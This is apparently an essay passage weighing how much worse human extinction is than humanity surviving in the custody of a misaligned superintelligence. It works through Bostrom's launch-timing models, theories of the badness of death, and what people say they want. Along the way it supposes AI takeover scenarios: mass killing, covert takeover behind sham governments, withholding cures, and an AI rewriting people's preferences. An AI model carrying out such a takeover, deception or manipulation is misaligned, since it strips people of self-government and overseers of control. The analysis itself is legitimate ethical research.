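| 1,400 years | discounted at 3% a year | 0.56 |
| 1,400 years | discounted at 5% a year | 0.68 |
| 1,400 years, twice as good | discounted at 3% a year, with a power of 0.74 | 0.39 |

In the discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, some readers called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary and thought life after success would be much longer. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. The choice matters a great deal for custody if all years count equally. With a billion years each under control, *s* falls to 4 × 10^-8. With 3% discounting, it falls only from 0.56 to 0.55, because years that far away count for almost nothing.

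A person might also think that life has no more to offer after a certain age. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and describes a version on which years beyond about seventy add little. Control's extra thirteen centuries would then be worth almost nothing, and custody with ordinary lifespans would be nearly as good as control unless life in custody was worse. Bostrom rejects the view and suspects that its appeal comes from the illness and loneliness that now come with old age. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year for excellent health. Another reason to doubt the value of the extra centuries is that the person living in the last of them may have little psychological connection with the person alive today.

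All these figures change if the AI cures ageing for the people it keeps. An AI that could run the world could presumably do this with a tiny part of its resources. If people in custody also lived 1,400 years, and as well as free people, *s* would be 1. At the illustrative welfare levels, it would again be 50/90, or 0.56. Whether the AI cures ageing could therefore matter more to living people than whether they govern themselves, unless captivity itself greatly harms them.

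The value of *s* also depends on age. Custody without life extension has an *s* of 0.004 for a 75-year-old with five years left and about 0.05 for a child with 75 years left. Both would lose nearly everything that control offered, but custody would give the child fifteen times as many years as the 75-year-old.

### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom uses the same life expectancies to ask whether people now alive should want superintelligence at all. His simplest model allows two options: never build it, or launch it at once with a probability *x* that everyone dies immediately. Without it, people live 40 more years on average. Launching raises their life expectancy if

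(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds when *x* is below about 97%. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, since about 170,000 people die every day without it. He had already weighed the same trade-off in *Astronomical Waste*, and *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of his 2014 book, lists the person-affecting perspective as a reason for speed.

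In the model, people who never build superintelligence have the same 40 years as people in custody with ordinary lifespans. If the two lives are equally good, the highest risk of universal death worth taking is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the value of custody relative to a successful launch. This threshold is 97% when *s* is 0.03 and 93% when *s* is 0.07, but with 3% discounting it is 44%. Someone who accepts the 97% figure is therefore committed to thinking that 40 more years of ordinary life, in custody or out of it, are worth very little compared with what a successful launch would bring.

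Bostrom limits his model to the interests of existing people and sets aside what he calls "arcane" matters, such as digital minds with moral status, aliens and the possibility that we live in a simulation. The model treats launching as a single event that somebody controls, so he adds others in which people can wait while safety improves. A short pause once the technology exists is often best in these models. He sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but says the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nonetheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

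### Adding custody to the model

The 97% threshold applies to the risk that everyone dies, which is lower than the risk of a misaligned takeover if some takeovers spare people. Bostrom notes this himself. Since it is far from certain that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, he writes, the highest tolerable risk of misalignment could plausibly be 100%. He doesn't work out the cases, but one more term is enough to do so. Let *x* now be the probability of a misaligned takeover, and let *L* be the average number of years that people have left after one, counting the dead as zero. Launching raises life expectancy if

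(1 − x) × 1,400 + x × L > 40

or, when *L* is below 40, if *x* is less than 1,360 / (1,400 − L).

If half of humanity survives and has 40 years each, *L* is 20 and the threshold is about 98.6%. Custody hardly changes the decision in this case, because 40 years for half the population is little compared with 1,400 for everyone. If half survive and the AI gives them 1,400 years each, *L* is 700 and no risk of takeover is too high, because even if takeover were certain, people would have a longer life expectancy than without superintelligence. The same would be true if only about 3% of people survived with 1,400 years each.

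Custody matters more when people discount the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, launching is worthwhile only if the risk of universal death is below 44%. If half of humanity would survive a takeover with ordinary lifespans, launching is worthwhile at a takeover risk of up to 61%. If everyone would survive with ordinary lifespans, launching is better at any risk below 100%, since a takeover would leave people with the years they already had.

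The prospect of custody also shortens the time people should be willing to wait before launch. In one case of Bostrom's model, the risk of failure starts at 50%, safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, and discounting is 3%. If failure kills everyone, the best wait is 11.3 years, by which time the risk is about 15%. If failure instead means custody with ordinary lifespans for everyone, the loss is only 44% as large, and the best wait is 3.6 years, with a risk of 34% at launch. So if everyone else reasoned this way, developers who made AI systems more likely to spare humans could bring about more takeovers. That would be a reasonable trade for presentists, but it could be a disaster for total utilitarians, who lose nearly everything in either kind of takeover.

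The result also depends on life in custody being worth living. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that Bostrom leaves out outcomes worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. The commenter mainly fears AI that obeys a few powerful people. That is not custody, but a misaligned AI could treat people just as badly, and longer lives would make it worse. If a takeover gave everyone 1,400 years as bad as ordinary life is good, *s* would be −1 and the highest acceptable risk of takeover would fall to about 49%. Another reader replied that masters have no economic reason to keep servants once machines do everything better. Even if so, people could still be mistreated out of cruelty or indifference.

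### Killing 97% to benefit the rest

In footnote 21 of the paper, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can stand more generally for the expected fraction of humanity that dies at launch. One reader built an objection on this. Consider two deals:

- With 97% probability everyone dies, and otherwise everyone lives another 1,400 years.
- An AI kills 97% of people for certain, and the remaining 3% live another 1,400 years.

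Each deal gives people now alive an expected total of 336 billion years of life, slightly more than the 320 billion they have without superintelligence, so the go/no-go model favours both. Yet almost everyone would think it monstrous to kill 97% of humanity so that the rest could live longer. The reader adds that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain killing to the gamble, because the survivors could have descendants. The reader concludes that if the certain killing is monstrous, the gamble must be at least as bad.

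Bostrom replied that he never meant the model to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model identifies only the conditions under which launching raises life expectancy, and it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years. There may also be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. Although a lottery gives everyone the same chance, it produces extremely unequal results, which some egalitarians would count against it.

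The reader answered that the objection also applies to the later models, at lower levels of risk. In Bostrom's basic waiting model, an initial risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year leads to a launch after about nine years, when the risk is still 32%. The parallel deal would kill 32% of humanity to benefit the other 68%.

The objection is strong against anyone who would decide only by adding up years of life. But it doesn't give a reason to leave the interests of living people out of the comparison, and a total utilitarian faces similar cases. Part of the horror at the certain killing may come from a belief that it is wrong to use some people as a means to lengthen the lives of others. An axiology alone cannot express that belief. The example does show that adding up life-years gives no weight to whether anyone survives to continue the species. By that measure, if life were as good in custody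 as in freedom, an AI that killed half of humanity and gave the rest long lives in custody would be as bad as an even chance of extinction or long free lives for everyone.

### Who would get the extra years

One reader objects that Bostrom's calculation applies the 1,400-year lifespan to everyone, although the rich, or the citizens of a few countries, might keep the treatments for themselves. If only 3,000 billionaires lived 1,400 years, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Custody with ordinary lifespans for everybody would then be almost as good as control, with an *s* above 0.99998. This is an extreme case, but the low figures for custody all depend on humans sharing the benefits of control.

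Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a launch of superintelligence and less time to wait for a safer one, so they should generally want it sooner. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to benefits for the worst off, would therefore favour an earlier date than someone who counted everyone's years equally. For the same reason, a prioritarian would care a great deal whether custody included medicine for the old.

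Several readers also asked why the paper does not estimate the chance of curing ageing without superintelligence, or of preserving people by freezing them until there is a cure. Bostrom models a sharp fall in death rates before launch and finds that it lengthens the best pause, but he does not say how likely it is. He agreed in the discussion that progress on longevity or cryonics would be a good reason to wait longer, though he thought few people would choose to be frozen. If a cure were found before a takeover, people now alive would lose 11.2 trillion years of life to extinction instead of 320 billion. If the AI let them keep the cure, the value of custody to them would move from near that of extinction to near that of control.

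In the basic model, a recommendation to wait three years becomes a recommendation to wait two years when people check again a year later, because safety improves on schedule and the death rate of the living stays constant. Another reader had suspected that the recommendation would stay at three years every time, so that nobody ever launched. This worry is more serious if the people in charge change. Bostrom notes in the paper that if decision-makers are always healthy and not very old, each could have their own reasons for a long delay, and the launch could be postponed indefinitely.

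### The cost of leaving everyone else out

One critic argues that, by the same reasoning, any earlier generation should have staked everything on a remote chance of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago as a result. Calculation supports a version of this charge. If only the years of people already alive count, and all those years count equally, a generation with 40 years left should accept a 90% risk of extinction for a 10% chance of 1,400 years of life, because 140 expected years are better than 40.

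Arrhenius shows that disregarding later people can give implausible results even when much less is at stake. In his example, an energy policy slightly benefits people now alive but fills the lives of people born later with misery. Without the policy, different people would be born and have very good lives. On a view that ignores everyone who exists in only one of the outcomes, the policy is better. Similarly, suppose an AI offered its captives 41 years instead of 40 on condition that it could torment their descendants, who would be entirely different people from those born if the captives refused. Presentism and necessitarianism both imply that accepting the offer would be better than refusing it.

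Living people may also want things other than more years of life. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objects that they want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and perhaps want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom partly agrees. He says he would not endorse the person-affecting stance as his full view, but that it may be one component of a more plausible and complex one. He argues that if ethics is complicated, it helps to isolate its elements and work out what each implies.

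Even a modest concern for later generations can justify a much later launch. One reader reran Bostrom's basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy to make the future safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, purely self-interested people would launch after eight months and expect to live another 1,120 years. People willing to give up a tenth of that would wait 11 years and expect another 1,008. The longer wait would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

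## How bad death in a takeover is for the person who dies

Bostrom assumes in his life-expectancy model that people who die in a takeover lose the years they would otherwise have lived. Some philosophers deny that death is a loss to the dead, and others think that losing distant years is a smaller loss than losing near ones. On a person-affecting view, the value of custody depends heavily on who is right. For a 20-year-old, *s* could be 0.04 or 0.70.

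### Three accounts of the harm

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued in his *Letter to Menoeceus* that death is nothing to us because good and evil require awareness, and death ends awareness. While we are alive, death has not come, and "when death is come, we are not". The argument assumes that a misfortune can harm only someone who exists when it occurs. If that assumption is right, a takeover that killed people painlessly would harm none of them, whatever their age.

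The deprivation account holds that death is bad for people because it deprives them of good life. According to Brinkerhoff (2021), many philosophers consider it the received view. Nagel (1970) defended it in *Death*, and Ben Bradley is among those who developed it later. Broome, in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, similarly treats what a person loses by dying as a quantity of good, and rejects the answers "everything" and "nothing". On this view, death is as bad for someone as their remaining life would have been good, and it benefits someone whose remaining life would have been miserable.

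Nagel argues that people can suffer a misfortune without minding it. Suppose a brain injury leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant, and a custodian meets all their needs. The patient is happy, but we pity the adult who has lost the rest of an adult life. An AI that did this to everyone in its custody would inflict a loss close to that of death. McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life*, imagines a man whose life's work collapses while he is on a remote island, where a shark kills him before the news arrives. On Epicurus's assumption, the collapse is a misfortune for him if it comes just before his death but not if it comes just after, which is hard to believe.

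The Roman poet Lucretius objected that nobody minds not having existed before birth, so nobody should mind not existing after death. Nagel replies that a much earlier birth would have produced somebody else, whereas a later death would have given the same person more life. He was not fully satisfied with this reply, because if people grew from spores that could have hatched thousands of years earlier, they might regret the lost time, but not in the way many people dread death.

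McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, sets out the time-relative interest account, which discounts a future good if the person who would enjoy it has only weak psychological ties to the person who dies. As McMahan, in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*, explains, the idea comes from a thought experiment of Parfit's. A surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into the bodies of his two brothers. The two survivors are different people, so they cannot both be him, yet he seems to keep most of what matters in survival. What makes it rational to care about one's own future is therefore not identity but ties such as memory, character, belief and desire. These ties come in degrees and normally weaken with time. In its simplest form, the account is

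strength of interest in a future good = size of the good × strength of the ties to oneself at that time

The table shows how much an infant, a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old would each lose under the three accounts if an AI killed them. It assumes that an ordinary lifespan would leave the infant 80 more years, the 20-year-old 60 and the 80-year-old 8, and that control would give each of them Bostrom's 1,400 years. The time-relative rows also assume that each year counts 2% less than the year before, and that the infant's ties to its future self are a twentieth as strong as an adult's. Losses are in years of good life, weighted where the account requires it.

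| Account and comparison | Infant | 20-year-old | 80-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epicurean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deprivation, compared with an ordinary lifespan | 80 | 60 | 8 |
| Deprivation, compared with control | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Time-relative, compared with an ordinary lifespan | 2 | 35 | 7 |
| Time-relative, compared with control | 2.5 | 50 | 50 |

*The Severity of Death* starts from the common judgement that death is worse for a 40-year-old than for an 80-year-old, and worse still for a 20-year-old. The deprivation account and McMahan's time-relative interest account both support this judgement when the alternative to death is an ordinary lifespan. When the alternative is life under AI control, the old lose as much as young adults do. The two accounts disagree about infants. An infant's death is worse than a young adult's or an old person's on the deprivation account with ordinary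 lifespans, but the least bad of the three on McMahan's.

A smaller loss does not make a killing less wrong. McMahan thinks it can be seriously wrong to painlessly kill someone who has only a day left to live and would spend it in bed, because the killing fails to respect them as an autonomous person.

### Which life the dead would have had

McMahan judges how bad a death is overall by asking how the person would have fared in the most similar world without the whole chain of causes that led to it. He does this in his example of the young woman and the bus.

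If that chain includes the building of a misaligned AI, removing the chain could leave people with no superintelligence and an average of 40 more years, or with a human-controlled superintelligence and 1,400 more years. McMahan suggests weighting uncertain goods by their probability. With a 10% chance of control and a 90% chance of an ordinary lifespan, the average loss would be 176 years. In 1988, he excluded worlds in which ageing has stopped because they were too unlike the actual world. That exclusion is harder to defend when the killer is a superintelligence that could have cured ageing.

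Custody is the right comparison when developers cannot prevent a takeover but can influence whether the AI spares people. Similarly, doctors who can prevent a cancer patient's haemorrhage but cannot cure the cancer should consider only what their treatment would give the patient. Sparing people would give the average person 40 more years of life if the AI allowed ordinary lifespans and 1,400 if it also cured ageing.

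People who die of old age in custody may also suffer a great loss. Nagel remarks that if people normally lived a thousand years, death at 80 would be a tragedy, and that as things are, it may just be a more common tragedy. McMahan agrees that ageing and death together deprive everyone of something good, but thinks pity depends on what people can reasonably expect. Nobody pities someone who longs to visit distant parts of the universe but cannot. An 80-year-old whose keeper could cure ageing but refuses to do so has a better claim to pity than one for whom no cure exists.

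More than one AI might be about to kill the same people. McMahan describes a cavalry officer shot by a soldier called Ivan during the charge of the Light Brigade. Had Ivan missed, another soldier, Boris, would have shot the officer seconds later. It would be absurd to say he lost only seconds of life. To measure his loss, we should imagine away the whole chain of causes that led to his death. That chain includes the war, so without it Boris would not have shot him either. Similarly, suppose a race between two companies produced both their AIs, and one kills everyone in March when the other would have done so in April. The victims lose far more than a month.

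An unrelated threat gives a different result. A bus kills Joe at 29, but he already had a disease that would have killed him within two months. The bus deprived him of only those two months, although he still suffered the great misfortune of having no long future. Similarly, if an asteroid were due to destroy all life in April, a takeover in March would deprive the people it killed of only the time until April. The method requires a distinction between causes and background conditions, and McMahan says he has no analysis of that distinction. It is hard to say whether competition between companies would be a cause of the killing or only a condition that made it possible.

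### When distant years count for less

If the weight of a year falls continuously at a rate *r*, then *T* more years of equally good life are worth

(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

If future years are discounted at 2% a year, 40 years of custody are worth about 27.5 units and 1,400 years under control are worth about 50. *s* is therefore about 0.55, compared with 0.03 when all years count equally.

| Annual fall in weight | 40 years | 1,400 years | *s* |
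|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,400 | 0.03 |
| 0.5% | 36 | 200 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 33 | 100 | 0.33 |
| 2% | 27.5 | 50 | 0.55 |
| 5% | 17 | 20 | 0.86 |

For a population with remaining years spread evenly from 0 to 80, the 2% rate gives an average *s* of 0.50. For the individuals in the earlier table, it gives 0.80 for the infant, 0.70 for the 20-year-old and 0.15 for the 80-year-old. The infant's weak ties don't affect the result, because they reduce the value of custody and the value of control by the same factor. If welfare is 50 under custody and 90 under control, the figure of 0.55 falls to 0.31.

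These results depend on the weight falling almost to zero. McMahan thinks that continuity of consciousness, even without shared memories or character, may justify a little concern for one's future. If that concern kept the weight of every later year at 0.05 or more, the 1,400 years would be worth 110 units and *s* would be 0.25. I also have an indirect reason to care about the distant future. I may have no ties to myself in 500 years, but I have ties to my nearer future selves, and they will care about what comes next.

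The arithmetic resembles Bostrom's discounting for time, but here the rate depends on how much people change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams thought it good that we are not immortal because we could not keep our present character. If free people transformed themselves so much that their ties to their earlier selves weakened by 5% a year, while people in custody stayed much as they were and their ties weakened by 2%, *s* would be about 1.4 with equal welfare. But McMahan points out that personal change need not weaken these ties. A person who becomes what they had long wanted to be is tied to their earlier self by that desire, so freely chosen change might weaken the ties much less than change imposed by an AI.

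McMahan also requires the ties to run through the same functioning brain. If an AI scanned people, destroyed their brains and ran them as software, their later happiness would not continue what mattered to them, and *s* would be 0. On Parfit's view, a perfect replica is as good as survival, so 40 more years as software would leave *s* at 0.55.

Discounting is harder to accept for suffering. At 2% a year, torture a century from now would count for about 14% as much as torture today. McMahan rejects this result in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, arguing that as a person's psychological ties to their future self weaken, the reason to give them future benefits weakens too, but the reason to prevent their future suffering does not. On this view, if custody is pleasant for a century and then becomes cruel, the cruelty should not be discounted.

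John Broome objects that one reading of the account ranks lives in a circle. He compares three lives divided into 70-year periods. The first has welfare of 1, then −1, then 4. The second has welfare of 1 in all three periods, and the third ends after one period at 1. Judged as wholes, the first life is best and the third is worst. But if the weight given to later welfare falls by 2% a year, then at the end of the first period, the good third period counts for slightly less than the bad second one. Stopping there seems better than going on, which ranks the third life above the first.

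McMahan replies that these claims do not conflict, because the preference for stopping concerns a person's interest at one time, while the other comparisons concern whole lives. He adds that his account measures interests, not how much worse a death makes the outcome. Using it to calculate *s* therefore goes beyond what he claims for it, because *s* compares outcomes.

### Infants and the interests they would acquire

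McMahan developed his account partly because the simple deprivation account implies that the worst time to die is just after one begins to exist. Few people believe that a fetus loses more by dying than a teenager does. The Global Burden of Disease study, which informs health spending, measures deaths by years of life lost, counting from birth. McMahan objects that this favours saving very premature babies over a larger number of ten-year-olds.

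McMahan's alternative also has a puzzling implication. Suppose a newborn will die at one month without treatment, and the treatment guarantees death at 35. On his account, death at 35 is the greater misfortune, yet most people would treat the baby. McMahan answers that a person can suffer a worse death and still have a better life. Postponing a takeover from a child's first month to age 35 would likewise give the child a worse death but a better life, so the small loss in the table does not support an early takeover.

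Greaves objects more generally that the account must specify which of a person's interests count: those they have now, those they will actually have, those they will have whatever happens, or all those they could have. These options parallel the theories about which people count, and have the same problems. Killing an infant is a small loss if only present interests count, but may be an enormous one if the interests it could have as an adult also count. If only interests that come to exist count, no one can use that rule to decide what to do, because its verdict depends on what the AI does. If the AI spares the infant, it grows up to have strong interests that survival served, but if the AI kills it, those interests never exist for death to frustrate.

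McMahan denies that he ever held the rule about actual interests. He suggests that a being's later suffering gives a reason to prevent its existence or survival, while its later benefits alone give little or no reason to keep it alive. He tests this on a fetus that needs treatment to survive. If the treatment would lead to a short period of mild pleasure and eventually to months of intense suffering before death, he thinks one should withhold it. If it would cause a few weeks of moderate suffering, followed much later by many years of happiness, he suspects most people would give it. That judgement counts against his proposal, because the fetus has almost no present interest in the happiness. Most people would likewise want an AI to spare a newborn for the sake of its later life.

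A person raised in custody from infancy might not wish for a different past. Their friends, partner and work would probably all differ from those they would have had if humans had kept control, and they could reasonably prefer the life that contained the people they loved. McMahan describes a similar problem for children injured before birth. On his account, custody might hardly be against an infant's interests, even if human control would have given it a much better life.

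These disputes matter more for medicine than for comparing custody with extinction. With 100 million births a year, children under one make up about 1% of the population and account for roughly 2.5% of the years of ordinary lifespan that people would lose.

### Eight billion deaths at once

On the deprivation account, the people who die lose a total of 320 billion years if they would otherwise have had an ordinary lifespan. Applying the 2% weighting to adults and children alike, without the reduction for infants, gives a total of about 200 billion units. Greaves (2015), in *The social disvalue of premature deaths*, criticises policy analysis that values a life only by its worth to the person living it. She argues that overpopulation makes it highly questionable to treat the effects on others as negligible.

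When everyone dies at once, no one is left to be affected by the deaths. If an ordinary death harms the bereaved as much as losing two good years of life, 8 billion separate deaths would add 16 billion years to the loss, while simultaneous deaths would add none. In this respect, killing everyone is less bad than 8 billion ordinary deaths. Killing half of humanity could cause more grief than killing all of it, though it would destroy only half as many years of life.

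The sum of the victims' losses also depends on whether they would have survived together. Because the AI killed everyone, the right comparison is with everyone living. Comparing each death with a life as the only survivor could instead give 8 billion small losses, since that life might be short and wretched. Once the sum includes what each person would have gained from the others' company, there is nothing more to count on a narrow person-affecting view. Any further badness must be impersonal or come from people's stake in projects that need a future humanity.

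### What an Epicurean can say for custody

For a strict Epicurean, painless extinction is no worse for anyone than control, so *s* has a denominator of zero. The only things left to compare are how people live and how they die. A terrifying or painful takeover harms its victims while they are still alive, so an Epicurean has a reason to prefer peaceful custody to a slow extinction. Miserable custody, however, would be worse than a painless death. On this view, a longer life is not better in itself. Epicurus compares the wise person to a diner who chooses the most pleasant food, not simply the largest portion.

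McMahan offers Epicureans a way to value survival. He argues that going on living can be good for a person even if dying would not be bad for them, just as being born can be good for someone even though never being born would have been bad for nobody. This requires giving up the principle that whatever is good for a person must be better for them than the alternative. McMahan sees no reason to apply that principle when one of the alternatives is not existing. On this view, killing is bad because it prevents something good, not because it harms the victim. If we count only the years of people now alive, custody with ordinary lifespans again has an *s* of 0.03.

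But McMahan says death would then be bad in the same way that it is bad when a happy person never comes into existence. An Epicurean who prefers custody on these grounds has no obvious reason to ignore the 10^17 people who could be born under it, or the 10^30 who could be born under control. If their lives count equally, *s* falls from 0.03 to 5.6 × 10^-14, the same value as on the total view.

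## What existing people want

Counting only years of good life leaves out much of what living people care about. On a preference-based account of value, an outcome is worse for people to the extent that it frustrates what they want, whether or not they feel it. Suppose an AI secretly took over and left human governments in place for show. People would go on voting without noticing, but anyone who wanted humans to govern themselves would have lost that. Similarly, if a mother dies believing that her children are safe when an AI has already killed them, things have gone worse for her than she knew.

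This account can give the far future some weight and still be person-affecting, because some of the 8 billion people now alive want future people to exist. It gives no weight to the wants of the 10^30 people who might live under AI control.

### Five things people want

The table sorts five common preferences by what would happen to them and gives made-up weights for two people, a parent who thinks mostly about family and an enthusiast for settling space.

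| Preference | Extinction | Custody | Parent's weight | Enthusiast's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To go on living | frustrates it | satisfies it, at least for an ordinary lifespan | 30 | 4 |
| For their children to live | frustrates it | satisfies it | 40 | 4 |
| For people to govern themselves | frustrates it | frustrates it | 10 | 1 |
| For their projects to last | frustrates it | depends on the project and the AI | 10 | 1 |
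| For humanity to have a great future | frustrates it | mostly frustrates it | 10 | 90 |

Of the five preferences, only those for survival and for the lives of one's children are clearly better satisfied under custody than under extinction. If control satisfies all five, and custody satisfies those two and half of the wish for lasting projects, *s* is 0.75 for the parent and about 0.09 for the enthusiast. If one person in a hundred were like the enthusiast and the rest were like the parent, the average *s* would be 0.74.

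*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a comfortable version of custody, in which people could have any quality of life "achievable with relatively meager resources". They could have nearly everything they wanted for themselves and their families, but not things that require power or a large part of the universe.

Some preferences are conditional. A person might want to govern themselves if they are alive, but have no view about self-government in a world without people. Only custody then frustrates that wish. For the parent, extinction would frustrate wants worth 90 points, and custody would frustrate wants worth 25, so *s* would be 65/90, or 0.72. The change is small because the parent gives self-government little weight. For someone who would rather die than live unfree, the same change could put custody below extinction.

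### Being killed or losing the stars

In the 2023 discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares and another participant disagreed about what people typically care about most. Soares put the cosmic endowment first, and the other participant replied that most people care far more about being killed.

The participant who wrote this also made a point about honesty. If an AI might well spare people, telling them they will almost certainly die could frighten them into supporting a cause for reasons they don't share. Similarly, climate activists shouldn't say that missing the latest emissions target will soon kill everyone.

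Soares denied misleading anyone, because every future he considered plausible for humanity involved something he would count as death. He agreed that "humanity will die" would wrongly describe a future in which people lived on in the solar system with primitive technology, but he thought such a future unlikely. The other participant replied that even this description was too grim, since an AI could give people more room and better technology while giving up little.

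Soares also disputed the claim about what people want. He wrote that many people say they care mainly about pleasant lives for themselves and their loved ones, but he guessed that "they'd realize on reflection that they were mistaken". Neither side offered evidence. Soares was answering a narrower claim than the one in the reply, which had mentioned society and humanity as well as loved ones. Someone who cares a great deal about whether humanity survives, but very little about how many galaxies it settles, would rank custody far above extinction for unselfish reasons.

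Some people in the discussion thought the killing wasn't the main issue. One view was that an AI takeover is obviously terrible whether or not the AI kills everyone, so it is odd for anyone's concern to depend on whether it does. Christiano said the chance of billions of deaths was unacceptably high whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and that he also cares a lot about humanity building an excellent civilisation.

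In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, on the website of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares later wrote that it matters both whether people now alive are killed and what happens in the long run. They see no fundamental conflict between these concerns, because they think the best way to protect both is to hold off on building superintelligence for the foreseeable future. That is a good answer to the question of whether to build it, but it doesn't help someone with a fixed budget choose between research to prevent takeovers and research to make an AI spare people if it takes over.

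### An estimate from one remark

In a related thread, Christiano made a comment that almost amounts to a value for *s*. He said that having no control over the future and a 50% chance of dying was "like 70% as alarming" as having no control and a 90% chance of dying. Let *c* be the alarm at losing control and *d* the further alarm at dying. If alarm rises in proportion to the probability of death, then

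c + 0.5d = 0.7 × (c + 0.9d)

This gives 0.3c = 0.13d, so losing control weighs about 0.43 as much as dying. Custody involves only the loss of control, while extinction involves both losses, so

s = d / (c + d) = 1 / 1.43 ≈ 0.70

Relying on this figure would be a mistake. Christiano was replying to someone who thought a 95% chance of death was obviously almost twice as alarming as a 50% chance. He wanted to show that this difference mattered little compared with whether people believe a takeover could happen at all, and a slightly different percentage would have supported his point equally well.

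| 50% risk of death, as a share of the alarm at 90% | Weight of losing control relative to dying | *s* |
|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.1 | 0.91 |
| 70% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 80% | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 0.24 |

Christiano added that his point would stand even if the lower risk were only 50% as concerning. Using that figure in the same equation makes custody better than control, which he obviously didn't mean.

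Alarm may not be proportional to risk either. Another participant compared the problem to a house that might flood this week, and said they would take much the same precautions at a 30% chance as at 80%. If alarm rose with the 0.6 power of the risk of death, someone who gave no weight to control, and whose *s* was 1, would still be 70% as alarmed by a 50% risk as by a 90% risk.

The answer also depends on how people imagine life under AI control. One participant worried that talk of AI kindness would lead readers to picture a small utopia where everyone now alive has a long and happy life. If the AI also gave back a small share of its resources, typical people might think this almost as good as never having lost control. But an AI with a trace of human kindness might also have a trace of the human enjoyment of power over others, and people who pictured that would give a much lower *s*. A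 useful survey would have to describe the survivors' lives before asking people to compare them with death.

### Needing people to come after us

Soares thinks people care more about the future than they say, and a thought experiment in Scheffler's *The Afterlife* (2012) gives some reason to agree. The title refers to the lives of other people after one's own death. Scheffler asks his audience to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Few people would be indifferent just because they would already be dead. A cancer researcher might well lose motivation, since a cure could be decades away and would soon have nobody to help. Yet cancer researchers today work cheerfully even though they may die before anyone finds a cure.

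Part of the horror in the asteroid case is that our loved ones would die early. Scheffler removes that part by using P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile. Everyone can live a full life, but there has been no recorded birth for more than 25 years. James imagines apathy spreading even to sex, food and music. Scheffler finds it plausible that people there would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, and he calls this the afterlife conjecture. He observes that everyone now alive will die before long and nobody treats that as a global emergency, but an end to births would be a catastrophe. He concludes that, in some respects, the coming into existence of people we will never know matters more to us than our own survival.

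The people in the novel may only be reacting to a shock, since they grew up expecting humanity to continue, whereas everyone grows up knowing that they will die. Scheffler doubts this explanation and thinks that people raised as the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start. He admits that this is conjecture about imagined circumstances, and a novel is not much evidence of how people would behave. Another possible objection is that human life is necessary for our projects in the way that oxygen is, and nobody says that oxygen matters more to them than survival. Scheffler answers that people care about the continuation of human life in its own right, and would see its end as a reason why other things no longer mattered.

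An AI that kept everyone comfortable but allowed no births would put people in almost the same position as James's characters. The British government in the novel promises "freedom from fear, freedom from want, freedom from boredom", but struggles to prevent boredom. If Scheffler is right, this kind of custody would frustrate much more than the wish for children. People would live out their full lifespans but might see little point in doing so.

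Custody with births is much better by this standard. Composers would still have audiences, and a religious community could still pass on its practices if the AI let it. Scheffler thinks people take comfort in expecting friends and family to outlive and remember them, because the future then seems like a party they had to leave early. Custody preserves that comfort too. Other activities would lose their point because of the AI's power rather than the asteroid. The AI might cure cancer quickly or forbid the cure, and it could overrule the institutions political reformers were working on at any time.

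We can change the asteroid case to separate survival from freedom. Suppose you learned that thirty days after your death an AI would take all power and then keep humanity in comfort for a billion years. You would probably still want to have children and finish your novel, though you might give up on constitutional reform. Now suppose you learned instead that humanity would remain free for a billion years but never reach another star. I doubt many people would find their work pointless. Scheffler's argument therefore implies that existing people have a strong interest in having successors, but it does little to show that they want the cosmic endowment.

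### Keeping humanity in existence

Humanity might also be worth preserving even if nobody wants it preserved. In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts his view that we should sustain humanity for its own sake with the view that we should maximise the number of happy lives. On his view, custody might preserve nearly everything that matters, as long as humanity in captivity is still the thing that was worth sustaining.

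That condition is hard to assess. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on what the word refers to, points out that Frick ends by asking what the survival of humanity means and gives no positive answer. The paper suggests that few people, when pressed, think humanity is just all the humans now living. Most seem to mean something more like a corporate body that is separate from its members. A company, for example, can cease to exist while all its employees are still alive. If humanity exists only while it directs its own affairs, an AI could end it while keeping every human alive.

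Captive animals suggest an answer somewhere in between. Conservationists breed species that have vanished from the wild, and they think a species that survives only in zoos is much better than no species. But they think so partly because they hope to release the animals one day, which permanent custody rules out.

### Preferences that the AI changes

People in custody might stop wanting what they can't have. If the parent in the table stopped caring about self-government and humanity's great future, the remaining wants would have a total weight of 80, of which custody would satisfy 75. This would raise *s* from 0.75 to 0.94 even though life in custody had not improved, and an AI that could rewrite minds might raise it to 1 within a day.

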